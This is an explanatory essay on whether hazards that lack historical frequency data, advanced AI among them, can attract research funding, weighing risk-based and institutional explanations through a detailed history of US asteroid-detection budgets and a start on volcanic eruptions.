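# Can Hazards Without Historical Frequency Data Win Research Budgets?

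## Frequency data and two explanations of why hazards get research money

Governments pay for research into hazards that could kill very large numbers of people, including asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions, pandemics, nuclear power accidents and, in recent years, advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these hazards have a record of how often they happen. Craters and telescope surveys give a rate for asteroid impacts, and written history gives a rougher one for epidemics. Advanced AI has no such record because it has never caused a catastrophe. This puts researchers who study the dangers of AI at a serious disadvantage if agencies allocate money according to the risks they can quantify, but it may matter little if agencies allocate it for other reasons.

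The New York environmental lawyer Michael Gerrard (2000), in *Risks of Hazardous Waste Sites versus Asteroid and Comet Impacts*, gave a striking example of money and estimated risk coming apart. Clean-up under Superfund, the US law on hazardous waste sites, cost about $6 billion a year, although the sites' current health risks appeared to be quite small. The money mainly protected hypothetical people who might live on the land later. On finding asteroids and comets that could hit the Earth, the US government spent about $3 million a year, or 0.05% as much. Yet Gerrard put the long-run toll of impacts at about 4,000 deaths a year, an average over a million years, since there is no confirmed death from an impact so far. (Congress has since become far more generous: The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget* lists $300 million in fiscal 2026 for a single asteroid-finding telescope.)

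Gerrard offered four reasons for the gap. Superfund mainly benefits the unborn, and people care about future generations. People also fear toxic chemicals much more than asteroids. Humans cause contamination but not asteroids. Finally, waste clean-up has a larger political constituency than the search for space objects.

That list does not include how well the two risks could be estimated. In an earlier article in *Asteroids and Comets*, Gerrard and Barber (1997) considered whether uncertainty explained the low spending, since impact estimates rest on sparse data and many assumptions. They doubted it, because Superfund risk assessments combine assumptions just as boldly. Concern for future generations is also a puzzling explanation, because an asteroid survey would mostly protect people not yet born too. Concern might fade over such long periods, but Gerrard and Barber pointed out that US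 engineers were designing a nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, to protect people 10,000 years ahead. They thought it mattered more that nuclear material had already killed large numbers of people and that someone can be blamed for waste.

### Rates, reference classes and expected deaths

The figure of 4,000 deaths a year is calculated in the same way as this smaller example. Suppose a river town's 200-year chronicle lists ten floods that killed about 20 people each and one that killed 400. The chronicle is frequency data, meaning a direct or reconstructed record of how often a kind of event has happened. A small flood has a 5% chance in any year (10 in 200) and a great flood 0.5% (1 in 200). Expected deaths per year are the chance of an event in a year multiplied by the deaths it would cause, summed over events of all sizes. Here that is 0.05 × 20 + 0.005 × 400 = 1 + 2, or three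 deaths a year, two-thirds of which come from the flood that happened only once.

Suppose the town built a levee a century ago, and only two small floods have got past it since. Someone who counts only the years with the levee gets 0.02 × 20, or 0.4 deaths a year. Both calculations are correct, but they use different reference classes, the sets of past events that an analyst treats as similar enough to estimate the chance of the next one. The shorter record also leaves out the great flood, so it doesn't show whether the levee would hold against another.

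Insurers face the same choice when they price a car policy. They can start from accidents among drivers in the same city, then narrow the group by age or type of car. There is never one correct class, and analysts have to choose by intuition, according to the AI as Normal Technology essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. For car accidents, different choices might shift the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate.

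For asteroids, Gerrard and Barber used an astronomer's round numbers, which assumed that a large object arrives four times in every million years and kills a billion people each time. That averages 4,000 deaths a year, or a yearly chance of one in a million for each person in their assumed world population of four billion. They compared the 4,000 with the 4,500 people who drowned in the United States in 1995, but their asteroid figure is for the whole world. The American share would have been fewer than 300 deaths a year. The arrival rate is also rough, since elsewhere the article gives a rate of about once in 500,000 years for objects a kilometre across, which is half as often.

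Other astronomers reasoned the same way. In the 1990s, Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro took an average interval of a few hundred thousand years between civilisation-disrupting impacts and calculated a chance of one in a few thousand for the next century. Clark Chapman's *How a Near-Earth Object Impact Might Affect Society* (2003) multiplied the deaths from a large impact, perhaps a quarter of humanity, by its yearly chance, and found a fatality rate like that of some other natural hazards and accidents. Actuarial legibility is the extent to which an analyst can state a hazard in this way, as a rate and an expected loss, as an insurer would, and it can be high even for a hazard that has never killed anybody.

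### Counts, mechanisms and judgement

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished probabilities that follow from general principles, as with dice, from those calculated from records of past cases, as with fire insurance. He separated both from estimates made with "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances", such as a manufacturer's judgment about whether to enlarge a factory, which is too unlike other cases to estimate from past records. Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. He argued that the difference is one of degree, since nothing is wholly unique and a loose enough notion of similarity will always yield some class.

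Estimates of the likelihood of catastrophes can usefully be divided into those based on counts of past events, on models of a mechanism, and on judgement. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of civilisational collapse, human extinction and related catastrophes, and found all three kinds.

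The river town counted past events, and researchers have applied the same method to asteroid impacts, very large eruptions, solar storms and even nuclear war. But a short record tends to miss rare events. If an asteroid of some size has a 0.4% chance of hitting in any year, there is about a two in three chance that a century of records contains no hit, and a naive count then gives a rate of zero. Beard and colleagues suggest also counting near misses, such as asteroids of that size that passed close by. Engineers call a smaller failure or near miss that could have led to the catastrophe a precursor. Precursors are more common than catastrophes, so people can count them.

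A mechanism-based estimate works from how a system operates and how its parts fail. To estimate the chance that research on dangerous influenza strains sets off a pandemic, one can multiply the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the chance that containment then fails. This requires no record of past pandemics from laboratories. But the result depends heavily on the inputs. Beard and colleagues describe two teams who applied the same simple model to this risk and reached answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million.

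In practice, estimates often combine counts of past events with knowledge of how a hazard works. Nobody has watched a kilometre-wide asteroid strike the Earth, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and use them to extrapolate how often large ones happen. Physicists use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests.

An analyst with neither a record nor a trustworthy model can offer only a subjective probability, which states a person's judgement. Such judgements are common even among specialists. Beard and colleagues found that 45% of their sources relied on them at least in part, including every source on AI. Lohn (2026) notes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that the AI estimates of a sceptical group and a concerned group differed 250-fold.

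### Two explanations that could each be wrong

One account of research budgets, the legibility explanation, holds that hazards win money because their risk can be counted. The idea began as advice. Arnold & Porter's *Comparative Risk Assessment in New York* (1996), a column from the law firm where Gerrard was a partner, argued for ranking environmental hazards by risk because money is limited, so the biggest problems should come first, and because a quantitative approach relies more on science and less on politics and public prejudice. New York State was already ranking its waste sites on a scale of one to five, largely by risk. If the idea also describes what governments do, research money should rise and fall with estimates of expected deaths, and hazards whose risk nobody can count should go unfunded.

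Money for well-counted causes of death does not fit this neatly. *Rethinking Aid Allocation* (2019) compared official development aid with deaths from several causes. In 2017 donors gave about $1,017 per death from HIV/AIDS, $246 from tuberculosis, $120 from malaria and $11 from modern pollution. Malaria killed more people than HIV/AIDS that year but received less than a fifth as much aid. These figures cover aid, not research funding, so they bear on the question only by analogy.

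Defenders of the legibility explanation can also reasonably reply that an agency that counts carefully should spend where the next dollar saves the most lives, which need not be where the most people die. Gerrard and Barber's calculations illustrate this. Valuing a life at $4 million to $8 million, as US cost-benefit analysts commonly did, they found that 4,000 deaths a year would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion annually. Astronomers were asking for far less: their proposed survey, Spaceguard, needed $50 million for telescopes and $10 million a year to run, roughly the price of cleaning up two to four average Superfund sites. A mismatch between spending and deaths is therefore weak evidence on its own. Stronger evidence is that in 2000 the government spent only $3 million a year on detection, less than a third of the survey's running costs.

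The institutional explanation is that research money follows host agencies, political allies, shocks and existing programmes more than risk estimates. A host agency is one whose staff and mission already suit the work, and a shock is an event that alarms the public or its leaders. Gerrard's point about constituencies fits this explanation, and his article with Barber gives further examples. The asteroid search used decades-old technology and so lacked the scientific prestige that attracts large grants. The only search programme in the southern hemisphere, in Australia, closed for lack of money. Vice President Dan Quayle was mocked for raising asteroids in a 1990 speech. Wars, depressions and explosions produce major new laws, but there had never been an asteroid crisis.

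This explanation is harder to refute because every funded programme sits in some agency and has some supporter in a legislature, so a historian who looks for allies afterwards will always find them. It can be tested only if it requires the shock, agency or ally to come before the money. It then fails wherever a research budget grew without any of these, or followed each revision of the risk estimate while the politics stayed the same.

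An outbreak or an explosion could raise research funding under either explanation, because it frightens people and also adds an event to the record. The psychological studies that Gerrard and Barber cite found that people deciding whether to buy flood insurance respond strongly to disasters that have struck others, especially people they know, and poorly to calculated odds. A record of past disasters may therefore influence people through their memory of the events rather than through calculated odds. We can separate the two explanations by comparing the change in the budget with the change in the estimated rate. If the river town suffers one more small flood next year, the count goes from 10 in 200 years to 11 in 201, and the estimated rate rises by about a tenth. If the town council then triples its flood research budget, it is responding to the shock rather than to the new rate.

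### What seven hazards can settle

Three questions can test both explanations. Were frequency data necessary for a hazard to win a substantial research budget? Were good data sufficient when the expected toll was heavy? When estimates changed, did budgets change in the same direction and by roughly the same proportion? The legibility explanation holds only if the answer to all three is yes. Under the institutional explanation, the answers should depend on who was backing the research and what had recently gone wrong.

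Research also produces frequency data. Spacewatch, the University of Arizona's asteroid programme, existed to generate statistics on asteroids and comets. If a hazard has good frequency data and a healthy budget today, the funding may have come first. The relevant estimate is therefore the one officials had when they made the funding decision.

The kind of spending also matters. A research budget pays for studying or detecting a hazard, or for learning to prevent it, while spending on stockpiles, clean-up and relief depends on other things. The cost of a vaccine stockpile depends on the number of doses, whatever scientists still need to find out, and one large purchase can exceed years of laboratory grants. Relief follows disasters by definition, so including it would make the institutional explanation true automatically. Gerrard's comparison mixes these kinds of spending by setting clean-up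 against detection. A telescope survey is closer to research on how waste sites harm people, which surely cost far less than $6 billion. His figures also differ in who paid, since the Superfund figure covers spending in the United States as a whole and the asteroid figure covers only federal spending. The comparison shows that public effort can be badly out of line with estimated deaths, but not that research on waste was two thousand times better funded than research on asteroids.

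Asteroids, large eruptions, pandemics, reactor accidents, ozone depletion, bioterrorism and AI make up a small and deliberately varied set. One hazard that won a large research budget without frequency data is enough to disprove the strict rule that such hazards never get funded. It would not disprove the looser claim that a good record usually helps. Testing that claim would take a large sample that includes hazards that never won any money and left few documents behind. All seven hazards here are prominent enough to be well documented, which biases the set towards hazards that somebody took seriously. They also differ in several ways at once, in deadliness, in the age of the science and in which department was in charge, so seven cases are too few to estimate how many dollars a frequency record is worth.

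## Asteroid impacts: falling estimated risk, rising budget

Asteroid impact is the best quantified of the seven hazards, so the legibility explanation should fit it well. Astronomers' estimate of the average yearly death toll fell from about 3,000 in the early 1990s to 91 in 2010. US spending on finding and deflecting asteroids then rose from a few million dollars a year to almost $300 million in 2024. Spending therefore did not simply track estimated risk, though the estimate may still have helped increase the budget in other ways.

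### How astronomers calculate the impact rate

Astronomers estimate the impact rate from three incomplete records: craters, fireballs and telescope surveys. The Moon has no weather to wear craters away, so scientists can count those on a patch of lunar ground, date the rock and work out how often objects struck it. Earth's crater record is much worse, because water and the movement of the crust have erased most craters, leaving a little over 170 known ones. Objects between 1 and 20 metres across hit the atmosphere often enough for instruments to count their fireballs directly. Telescope surveys cover most of the sizes that could do serious harm.

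Surveys find big, pale asteroids before small, dark ones, and ground-based telescopes can hardly detect anything close to the Sun in the sky. To correct for these biases, astronomers simulate a population of asteroids, run the survey on it in software and calculate what share the telescope would have detected. They also use rediscoveries to estimate how many asteroids are left to find. If nine out of ten objects that a telescope detects on a new sweep are already in the catalogue, roughly a tenth of the objects of that kind remain undiscovered.

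Corrections of this sort lie behind the figures in the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), a review of asteroid surveys by a committee of scientists. The committee worked with an estimate of about 940 near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to ours) wider than 1 kilometre. Models of their orbits gave each one an average chance of 1.6 in a billion of hitting the Earth in any year. Multiplying the two gives the rate:

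940 × 0.0000000016 = 0.0000015 impacts a year, or one impact in about 665,000 years.

The committee's own table gives 700,000 years, which is the same figure rounded more coarsely. Smaller objects are far more numerous and strike more often. The table estimates that a 140-metre object strikes every 30,000 years on average, and a 25-metre one every 200 years.

In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) made a new estimate of how often objects wider than 140 metres, which can devastate a region, hit the Earth. Six undergraduates did the work as a one-semester project. They took five million simulated asteroids from a model of the near-Earth population and followed each one's orbit for 150 years, using about 780 hours of queries to NASA's orbit calculator. Three hit the Earth, which is a chance of 4 in a billion per asteroid per year.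 For the roughly 22,800 such objects that exist, that means about one impact every 11,000 years. The precision is modest, since four hits would have given one impact every 8,000 years and two would have given one every 17,000.

Their list of earlier estimates for objects of roughly this size starts in 1941 and ranges from one impact in 100,000 years to one in 2,000, with no steady trend. Ernst Öpik's 1958 estimate, about one in 22,000 years, is very close to two estimates from the 2020s. Astronomers had a usable rate for 140-metre objects four decades before Congress first asked NASA, the US space agency, to survey asteroids of any size. Being able to estimate how often impacts happen was clearly not enough, on its own, to bring in money.

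### From impacts to deaths

The number of deaths per impact is much harder to estimate than the number of impacts. For smaller objects, researchers use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate the blast, then lay it over a map of where people live. About three-quarters of impacts kill nobody, because they fall in the ocean or on empty land. For the largest objects, the blast would cause few of the deaths. Most victims would starve after dust and smoke chilled the planet and harvests failed.

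Nobody knows how big an asteroid has to be to do that. The modelling the committee cited suggested a diameter of 2 to 3 kilometres. A NASA team in 2003 chose 1.5 kilometres to be cautious, and the committee kept that threshold. It then assumed that an impact at the threshold would kill a tenth of humanity, rising to everyone for an object 10 kilometres across.

Alan Harris of the Space Science Institute, who produced the committee's death estimates, gave a simplified version of the calculation in Scientific American's *Competing Catastrophes*. Like Gerrard and Barber, he assumed a billion deaths per large impact, but with one such impact every million years instead of four. That gives an average of 1,000 deaths a year.

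Roughly half of the published 91 deaths a year depended on setting the threshold at 1.5 kilometres, a cautious assumption about climate. By Harris's count, about 30 objects wider than that remained undiscovered when the committee wrote. Each had a 1.6 in a billion chance of hitting Earth in a given year, for a combined chance of about one in 20 million. If an impact killed a tenth of a world population of 6.9 billion, these objects would add an average of 33 deaths a year, and somewhat more if the larger ones killed more than a tenth. If the threshold is 3 kilometres instead, this part of the toll disappears, apart from a small contribution from comets on very long orbits, because surveys had already found every near-Earth asteroid above that size.

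Other parts of the estimate were also unsettled. Some researchers think that waves from an ocean impact would break far offshore, on the continental shelf, and drown few people. Harris therefore cut the estimated tsunami toll, but the committee warned that the cut might not be justified. Conversely, the estimate may be too low for objects like the one that exploded near the Tunguska river in 1908 and flattened at least 2,000 square kilometres of Siberian forest. The energy of that airburst is usually estimated at 10 to 20 megatons, but if 3 to 5 megatons could have done the damage, such objects arrive every few hundred years rather than every 2,000.

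The asteroid figure is thus a count multiplied by a mechanism-based estimate. The count is accurate to within a small factor. The mechanism, which accounts for most of the estimated deaths, is a model of a disaster that nobody has observed.

### Why the estimate kept falling

The estimate came down in two stages, for different reasons. In a 2004 paper quoted by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2013), the astronomer Clark Chapman put the original figure at perhaps 3,000 deaths a year, about as many as die in airliner crashes and close to the 4,000 that Gerrard and Barber used. He wrote that the estimate had since dropped to about 1,000 because astronomers now believed that there were fewer kilometre-wide asteroids and that it would take a bigger one to cause a global disaster. The first drop therefore corrected an overestimate and did not mean that the Earth had become safer.

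The second fall in estimated risk came from surveying asteroids. In 1998 Congress set a goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre within ten years, through the Spaceguard Survey. By 2010 astronomers had found about 85% of them and shown that none of those found would hit the Earth in the next century. These findings reduced the expected toll from over 1,000 deaths a year to 91.

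The 91 deaths are residual risk, the estimated risk that remains after surveys have found and ruled out some of the possible threats. Astronomers cannot say where an undiscovered asteroid is heading, so they give it the average chance of hitting the Earth. Once they know its orbit and can rule out an impact, they remove it from the estimate. With 85% of the 940 large objects removed, about 141 remain, and 141 × 1.6 in a billion is one impact in about 4.4 million years. The estimate falls because astronomers learn which asteroids will miss, while the asteroids' courses stay the same. The committee compared this to looking both ways before crossing a road, which does not change the traffic. A survey could also find an asteroid on a collision course, which would sharply raise the estimated risk.

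Asteroid surveys lower the estimated risk that advocates would cite to ask for more money, which matters for any test of the legibility explanation. An agency that allocated funds strictly by expected deaths would fund the search at first, then cut that funding as the search succeeded.

Later estimates kept falling. In 2003, the NASA team predicted a residual toll of about 150 deaths a year by 2008, with a range of 36 to 813 due mostly to uncertainty about the largest impacts. According to GiveWell, Harris put the figure at 64 in a 2012 talk and expected it to reach 33 by 2030. The 2025 calculation by Nugent and colleagues gives a rate but no death toll. They were wary of averages, which hide the difference between common impacts that do local damage and very rare ones that could affect everybody.

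Before the survey, large asteroids accounted for most of the expected deaths. By 2010, the undiscovered large asteroids and all the smaller ones contributed about equally, so the NASA team proposed searching next for asteroids down to 140 metres across. After that search, most of the remaining risk might come from comets on very long orbits, which would give at most a few years' warning.

### Climate change and the table of expected deaths

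The committee put its estimate of 91 asteroid deaths a year in a table beside the yearly toll from other causes. Sharks kill between three and seven people a year, earthquakes 36,000, malaria a million and tobacco five million. An early draft also included a World Health Organization estimate that climate change was killing 150,000 people a year, but the steering committee removed it.

Mark Boslough, a physicist at Sandia National Laboratories who sat on one of the study's panels, objected to the removal of climate change figures from the report, which included his dissent as an appendix. According to Boslough (2010), in *Minority Opinion*, the steering committee argued that a debate about climate change could distract from the subject and that climate numbers were irrelevant to asteroids. He called the first reason inappropriate because nobody should take data out of a report to avoid political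 controversy. He called the second wrong because about half of the estimated asteroid deaths came from impacts that would kill mainly by changing the climate, and because climate change was the only other entry in the draft that could cause sudden, worldwide catastrophe.

He also compared the chances of a global catastrophe this century. He put the chance from an asteroid at 0.0005%, assuming the 1.5-kilometre threshold. Based on recent models, he put the chance from human-caused warming at 2% if catastrophe requires 8°C, and more than 20% if 4°C is enough. Under the sensitive assumption for both hazards, warming was 40,000 times more likely to cause a catastrophe. This is the weakest part of his dissent, since the warming figures came from models presented at a conference a few months earlier and change tenfold depending on the temperature chosen as the threshold.

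A note in the published table gives a different reason from the two he reported. According to the note, the steering committee did not think a reliable estimate of climate deaths was available, "among other reasons". Irwin Shapiro, who chaired the committee, told Scientific American that he recalled no discussion of human-caused climate change. He had worried about mixing figures based on real statistics with figures based on assumptions, some of them shaky. Michael A'Hearn, a panel member, told the magazine that people doubted the predictions of climate deaths and also feared a distraction. He would have cut the table further and kept only separate events with identifiable victims.

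A'Hearn's rule would have excluded asteroids. None of the 91 deaths has an identifiable victim, and no death certificate would ever list an impact as the cause of most of them. Boslough made this point too, and he was right that the asteroid figure depended as much on assumptions as the one it displaced. The World Health Organization attributed part of the existing death toll from malaria, malnutrition, diarrhoea and floods to warming that had already happened. Its estimate involves some guesswork, but it at least starts from people who died.

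The steering committee was right to worry about distraction, as press coverage of the dispute soon showed. Harris agreed with much of the dissent and regretted that it drew attention away from the report's main message. But the report's table misled readers about which hazards experts can count. The asteroid toll looked solid because the committee was comfortable printing it, while the committee left out the climate toll because it was uncomfortable with that figure. Whether a hazard appears countable depends partly on such decisions.

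Two years earlier, Boslough and Harris had argued in a conference poster that asteroid researchers had been much better than climate researchers at describing their worst case to policymakers, although the climate threat was over a thousand times greater. If so, this did not bring asteroid research more money than climate research. NASA spent $2.1 billion on Earth science in 2024 and $297 million on planetary defence (finding asteroids and learning to deflect them), according to its *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025). Earth science covers much besides climate, so the sevenfold gap overstates the difference. Still, climate change, whose death toll was too uncertain for the table, was part of a much larger research programme.

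### Dreier's account of the budget

Casey Dreier collected the yearly budget figures and tried to explain them in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (2019). He is chief of space policy at The Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration and asteroid detection. The table below uses his figures up to 2019, figures for 2023 from the NASA Office of Inspector General's audit of the programme, *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), and figures for 2024 from NASA. All are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

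| Fiscal year | Total | New spacecraft | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 2011 | 7.8 | 0 | 7.8 |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 0 | 20.4 |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 0 | 40.5 |
| 2017 | 60.0 | 16.1 | 43.9 |
| 2019 | 157.0 | 98.0 | 59.0 |
| 2023 | 135.5 | 90.0 | 45.5 |
| 2024 | 296.7 | 255.7 | 41.0 |

The total budget grew ninetyfold between 2008 and 2024. Spending on "Everything else", which is mostly ground-based telescopes and analysis of their observations, was about the same in 2024 as in 2014, so it fell after inflation. Almost all the growth over that decade paid for two spacecraft. They were the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), which hit a small asteroid in 2022 and changed its orbit, and NEO Surveyor, an infrared telescope that will search for asteroids from space.

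Dreier begins in 2005, when Congress required NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or wider by 2020 but provided no funds. For the next five years NASA spent less than $4 million a year on the search, about 0.02% of its total spending and less than the travel budget for its headquarters staff. He argues that the reasons for an asteroid survey were the same in 2005 as in 2019, since everyone already knew that a big impact would be terrible. He concludes that the change in the budget must have had a political cause.

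Early in 2010 the White House made the first big request for the asteroid search, asking for $20.8 million for fiscal 2011, up from $3.8 million. A few months earlier a presidential committee had judged NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon unsustainable, and had suggested a near-Earth asteroid as one possible stop on the way to other destinations. The White House proposed cancelling the Moon programme in the same budget, and justified the extra search money partly on the grounds that the asteroids NASA found might be destinations and resources for exploration. Later that year a new national space policy told NASA to send people to an asteroid by 2025. Congress gave the search only $7.8 million in 2011, but provided the full $20.4 million a year later.

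The second jump followed the same pattern. For fiscal 2014 NASA proposed doubling the search budget to $40.5 million. In the same request it introduced the Asteroid Redirect Mission, in which a robot would tow a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to visit. NASA first had to find a suitable asteroid, and in justifying the increase it said the search would support the mission.

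In February 2013, an 18-metre object exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, blowing out windows and injuring more than 1,000 people. Dreier thinks the explosion is unlikely to have caused the 2014 budget increase, because the White House had already settled its 2014 request by then.

Dreier thinks the third jump probably had a local cause. Congress gave the programme $10 million more than the White House asked for in 2017 and $26 million more in 2018, and funded DART before NASA had formally proposed the mission. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University in Maryland, which managed DART, was finishing a solar probe and had no other planetary mission of its own to move its staff to. Dreier calls this the likely source of the sudden interest in Congress. In 2019 NASA asked for $150 million, three times its previous request, mainly because it now had a spacecraft to build.

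The timing fits his account better in 2014 than in 2011. *Defending Planet Earth* came out in January 2010, almost when the 2011 request did, and the request cited both the report and human spaceflight, so either could have persuaded officials. A budget request also shows how NASA justified an increase, which may differ from why anyone wanted it. NASA later abandoned the plan to retrieve an asteroid, yet funding for ground-based searching stayed near $40 million. Human spaceflight may have got the search its larger budget, but by then the search was an established programme and could keep it. The institutional explanation also predicts this, but it is compatible with many outcomes.

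### What the death estimate did for the money

The strongest evidence for the legibility explanation comes from before Dreier's period. Chapman wrote that the comparison between impacts and other causes of death "motivated the Spaceguard Survey". He had co-written one of the best-known estimates, in 1994, so he was in a position to know, but he may also have been inclined to think that the estimate mattered. Legislators also had the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 on their minds. Its fragments hit Jupiter in July 1994 and left dark scars that were visible through telescopes on Earth for months.

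If the risk estimate did lead the government to fund the survey, the funding was very small. In 2000, when Gerrard compared asteroid detection with Superfund, the government was spending $3 million a year on detection.

The death estimate more clearly influenced which objects NASA was told to find. The first target size, 1 kilometre, came from concern about a global catastrophe. The 2003 team then calculated which sizes accounted for the remaining expected deaths and recommended finding 90% of objects wider than 140 metres, the goal that Congress wrote into the 2005 law. NASA missed the deadline and had found only about 45% of those objects by April 2025, up from 24% in 2014, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. In 2022 Congress told NASA to give priority to NEO Surveyor, a telescope intended largely to meet this goal, and to report every year until it reached 90%.

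An estimate can lead to a budget this way, but slowly. The telescope entered full development seventeen years after the law passed, and the law had no visible effect on the accounts in its first five years.

Dreier concedes part of the legibility case, writing that the 2010 report helped lay the scientific and policy foundations for more funding, including examples of what larger budgets could achieve. The National Research Council estimated the cost of the work as well as the risk. According to GiveWell, it estimated that $50 million a year would have been enough to reach the 140-metre goal by 2030, ten years late. NASA's programme reached $50 million in 2016, though $6.4 million of that went to DART.

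A defender of the legibility explanation could also argue that the budget was catching up with a long-neglected risk, but the increase came after expected deaths had fallen by more than nine-tenths, without any new estimate that made asteroids look more dangerous. At the values that Gerrard and Barber put on a life, 91 deaths a year would justify spending $364 million to $728 million annually. Even the 2024 budget is below that range, so it isn't extravagant by this measure. But at the same values, the 3,000 deaths a year expected in the early 1990s would have justified $12 billion to $24 billion annually. If expected deaths had set the budget, the increase should have come then.

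### A telescope that survived the cuts

NEO Surveyor struggled for funding for years before it became difficult to cancel. Planetary defence has a practical purpose but sits in a part of NASA that prizes discovery. The NASA Office of Inspector General found evidence from several scientific bodies that this put it at a disadvantage when missions competed for money. The telescope began as a 2016 proposal for an infrared camera in space. NASA did not give the project the funding it requested in 2021, and in 2023 the project needed $174.2 million and received $90 million. The delays raised its estimated cost from about $1 billion to $1.6 billion and pushed the launch from 2026 to no later than June 2028. As of May 2025, the planetary defence office had one full-time civil servant, the same number as the programme had in 2014.

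For 2026, the Trump administration proposed cutting NASA's spending on planetary science by 32%, from $2,764 million in 2024 to $1,891 million. It proposed a slight increase for planetary defence, from $296.7 million to $304.2 million, including a rise for the NEO Surveyor telescope from $255.7 million to $266.3 million. The Planetary Society reported that Congress rejected most of the cuts, giving planetary science $2,541 million and NEO Surveyor $300 million.

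The administration tried again for 2027, proposing a 46% cut to all NASA science. Dreier (2026), in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, counted 53 missions that probably faced termination, and NEO Surveyor was not among them. In May 2026 a House committee approved at least $283.7 million for the telescope and $2.5 billion for planetary science, according to *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. The Senate's version was still at an early stage in mid-November, and the final amount was undecided. Marcia Smith (2026), in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*, reported that a subcommittee proposed $7.43 billion for NASA science, slightly more than in 2026. NEO Surveyor was still in development in late October 2026, according to NASA (2026).

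NEO Surveyor seems to have survived mainly because it was nearly finished, rather than because the government had begun to take the asteroid risk seriously. Dreier lists it with two missions that have no protective purpose: the Dragonfly probe, which will explore Saturn's moon Titan, and the Roman Space Telescope, which will study the distant universe. All three began under earlier administrations, were at the peak of construction and had launches due within about two years. The 2026 request raised Dragonfly's funding from $360 million to $494 million, a far bigger increase than NEO Surveyor's. Officials may also have liked NEO Surveyor's purpose, but they treated it the same way as other nearly finished spacecraft.

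The same 2026 request would have cancelled a mission to the asteroid Apophis, which will pass within 20,000 miles of the Earth in April 2029. When astronomers discovered Apophis in 2004, they could not rule out a collision on that pass, but they have since done so. The asteroid is more than 300 metres across, and a close look at it would help engineers who might one day have to push away one of that size, though an administration that cared only about the probability of impact could reasonably drop the visit. Congress gave the mission $20 million to continue.

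Planetary defence funding is set to fall steeply whoever is in charge, because spending on the telescope's construction will end. The 2026 request projected $346 million for 2027 and $81 million for 2028. Funding for the rest of the programme would stay between $38 million and $51 million through 2030. The Inspector General urged NASA to draw up a long-term plan for what comes next.

### What 2024 YR4 changed

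In January 2025 NASA had to use its impact-warning procedure for a real asteroid, 2024 YR4. A telescope built to give last-minute alerts had discovered it, and calculations showed that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. When the estimated chance passed 1%, a 2017 NASA directive required the agency to notify the White House, Congress and other departments. NASA also informed the United Nations. In February, further observations reduced the estimated chance of an impact in the next century to almost nothing.

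It is normal for the probability to rise before it collapses, as it did here. Suppose the first observations show that an asteroid will be somewhere on a line a million kilometres long when it crosses the Earth's path. If every point on the line is equally likely, the Earth, at 12,700 kilometres across, covers about 1.3% of it. Better observations shorten the line to 500,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance doubles to about 2.5%. Another night's data then shortens the line until the Earth is no longer on it, and the chance drops to nearly zero. Most false alarms will follow this course, and officials who react to the first rise will usually be reacting to an asteroid that misses.

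2024 YR4 had almost no bearing on the long-run impact rate, since it added one object to a catalogue of over 38,000 and left the average interval between impacts unchanged. As a shock, however, it was a fair test of the institutional explanation, because it put a specific date on a possible disaster and got attention at the highest levels of government.

The effect on the budget was hard to see. NASA's 2026 request, published on 30 May 2025, three months after the all-clear, put planetary defence 2.5% above the 2024 budget. All of the increase was for NEO Surveyor, whose cost and schedule NASA had fixed in November 2022. Money for everything else, including the telescopes that find and track objects like 2024 YR4, would fall from $41 million to $38 million. Congress later gave NEO Surveyor more than NASA had requested, but in a bill that restored funding across NASA science, so little of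 that increase can be attributed to the asteroid scare. An effect might still appear in later budgets.

Earlier scares had led to activity in Congress but little money. Apophis alarmed astronomers in December 2004, and the law with the 140-metre goal followed in 2005, without funding. Within weeks of the Chelyabinsk explosion, two House Democrats called for more spending in *The Washington Post* and a Republican committee chairman announced a hearing. By then, a proposal to double the search budget for 2014 was already on its way to Congress. The White House's 2015 request, the first it wrote after the explosion, was for $40 million, half a million less than the year before.

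## Large volcanic eruptions: a known rate and little money

The largest volcanic eruptions disturb the global climate and happen far more often than impacts by large asteroids. Geologists have published estimates of how often these eruptions occur since at least the 1990s, but a known rate has not been enough to attract much research money. The United States spends a modest sum on monitoring its own volcanoes and has no dedicated programme for eruptions that would do harm worldwide.

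Volcanologists measure an explosive eruption by the mass of material it throws out. Its magnitude is the base-10 logarithm of that mass in kilograms, minus 7. A magnitude 7 eruption ejects 10¹⁴ kilograms, or 100 billion tonnes, and each additional point means ten times as much mass. The last magnitude 7 eruption was Tambora, in present-day Indonesia, in 1815. It killed tens of thousands of people on the surrounding islands, and its sulphur dimmed the sun enough to ruin harvests in Europe and North America the following year.

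### Reading eruptions from ice and ash

Ash and pumice settle on land and on the sea floor, where geologists can date the layer and estimate its volume. Sulphur gas travels further. High in the atmosphere it turns into droplets of sulphuric acid, which spread around the world and fall with the snow in Greenland and Antarctica. Each year's snow is compressed into a layer of ice, so researchers can date an eruption from a spike of sulphate in an ice core even if nobody knows which volcano erupted.

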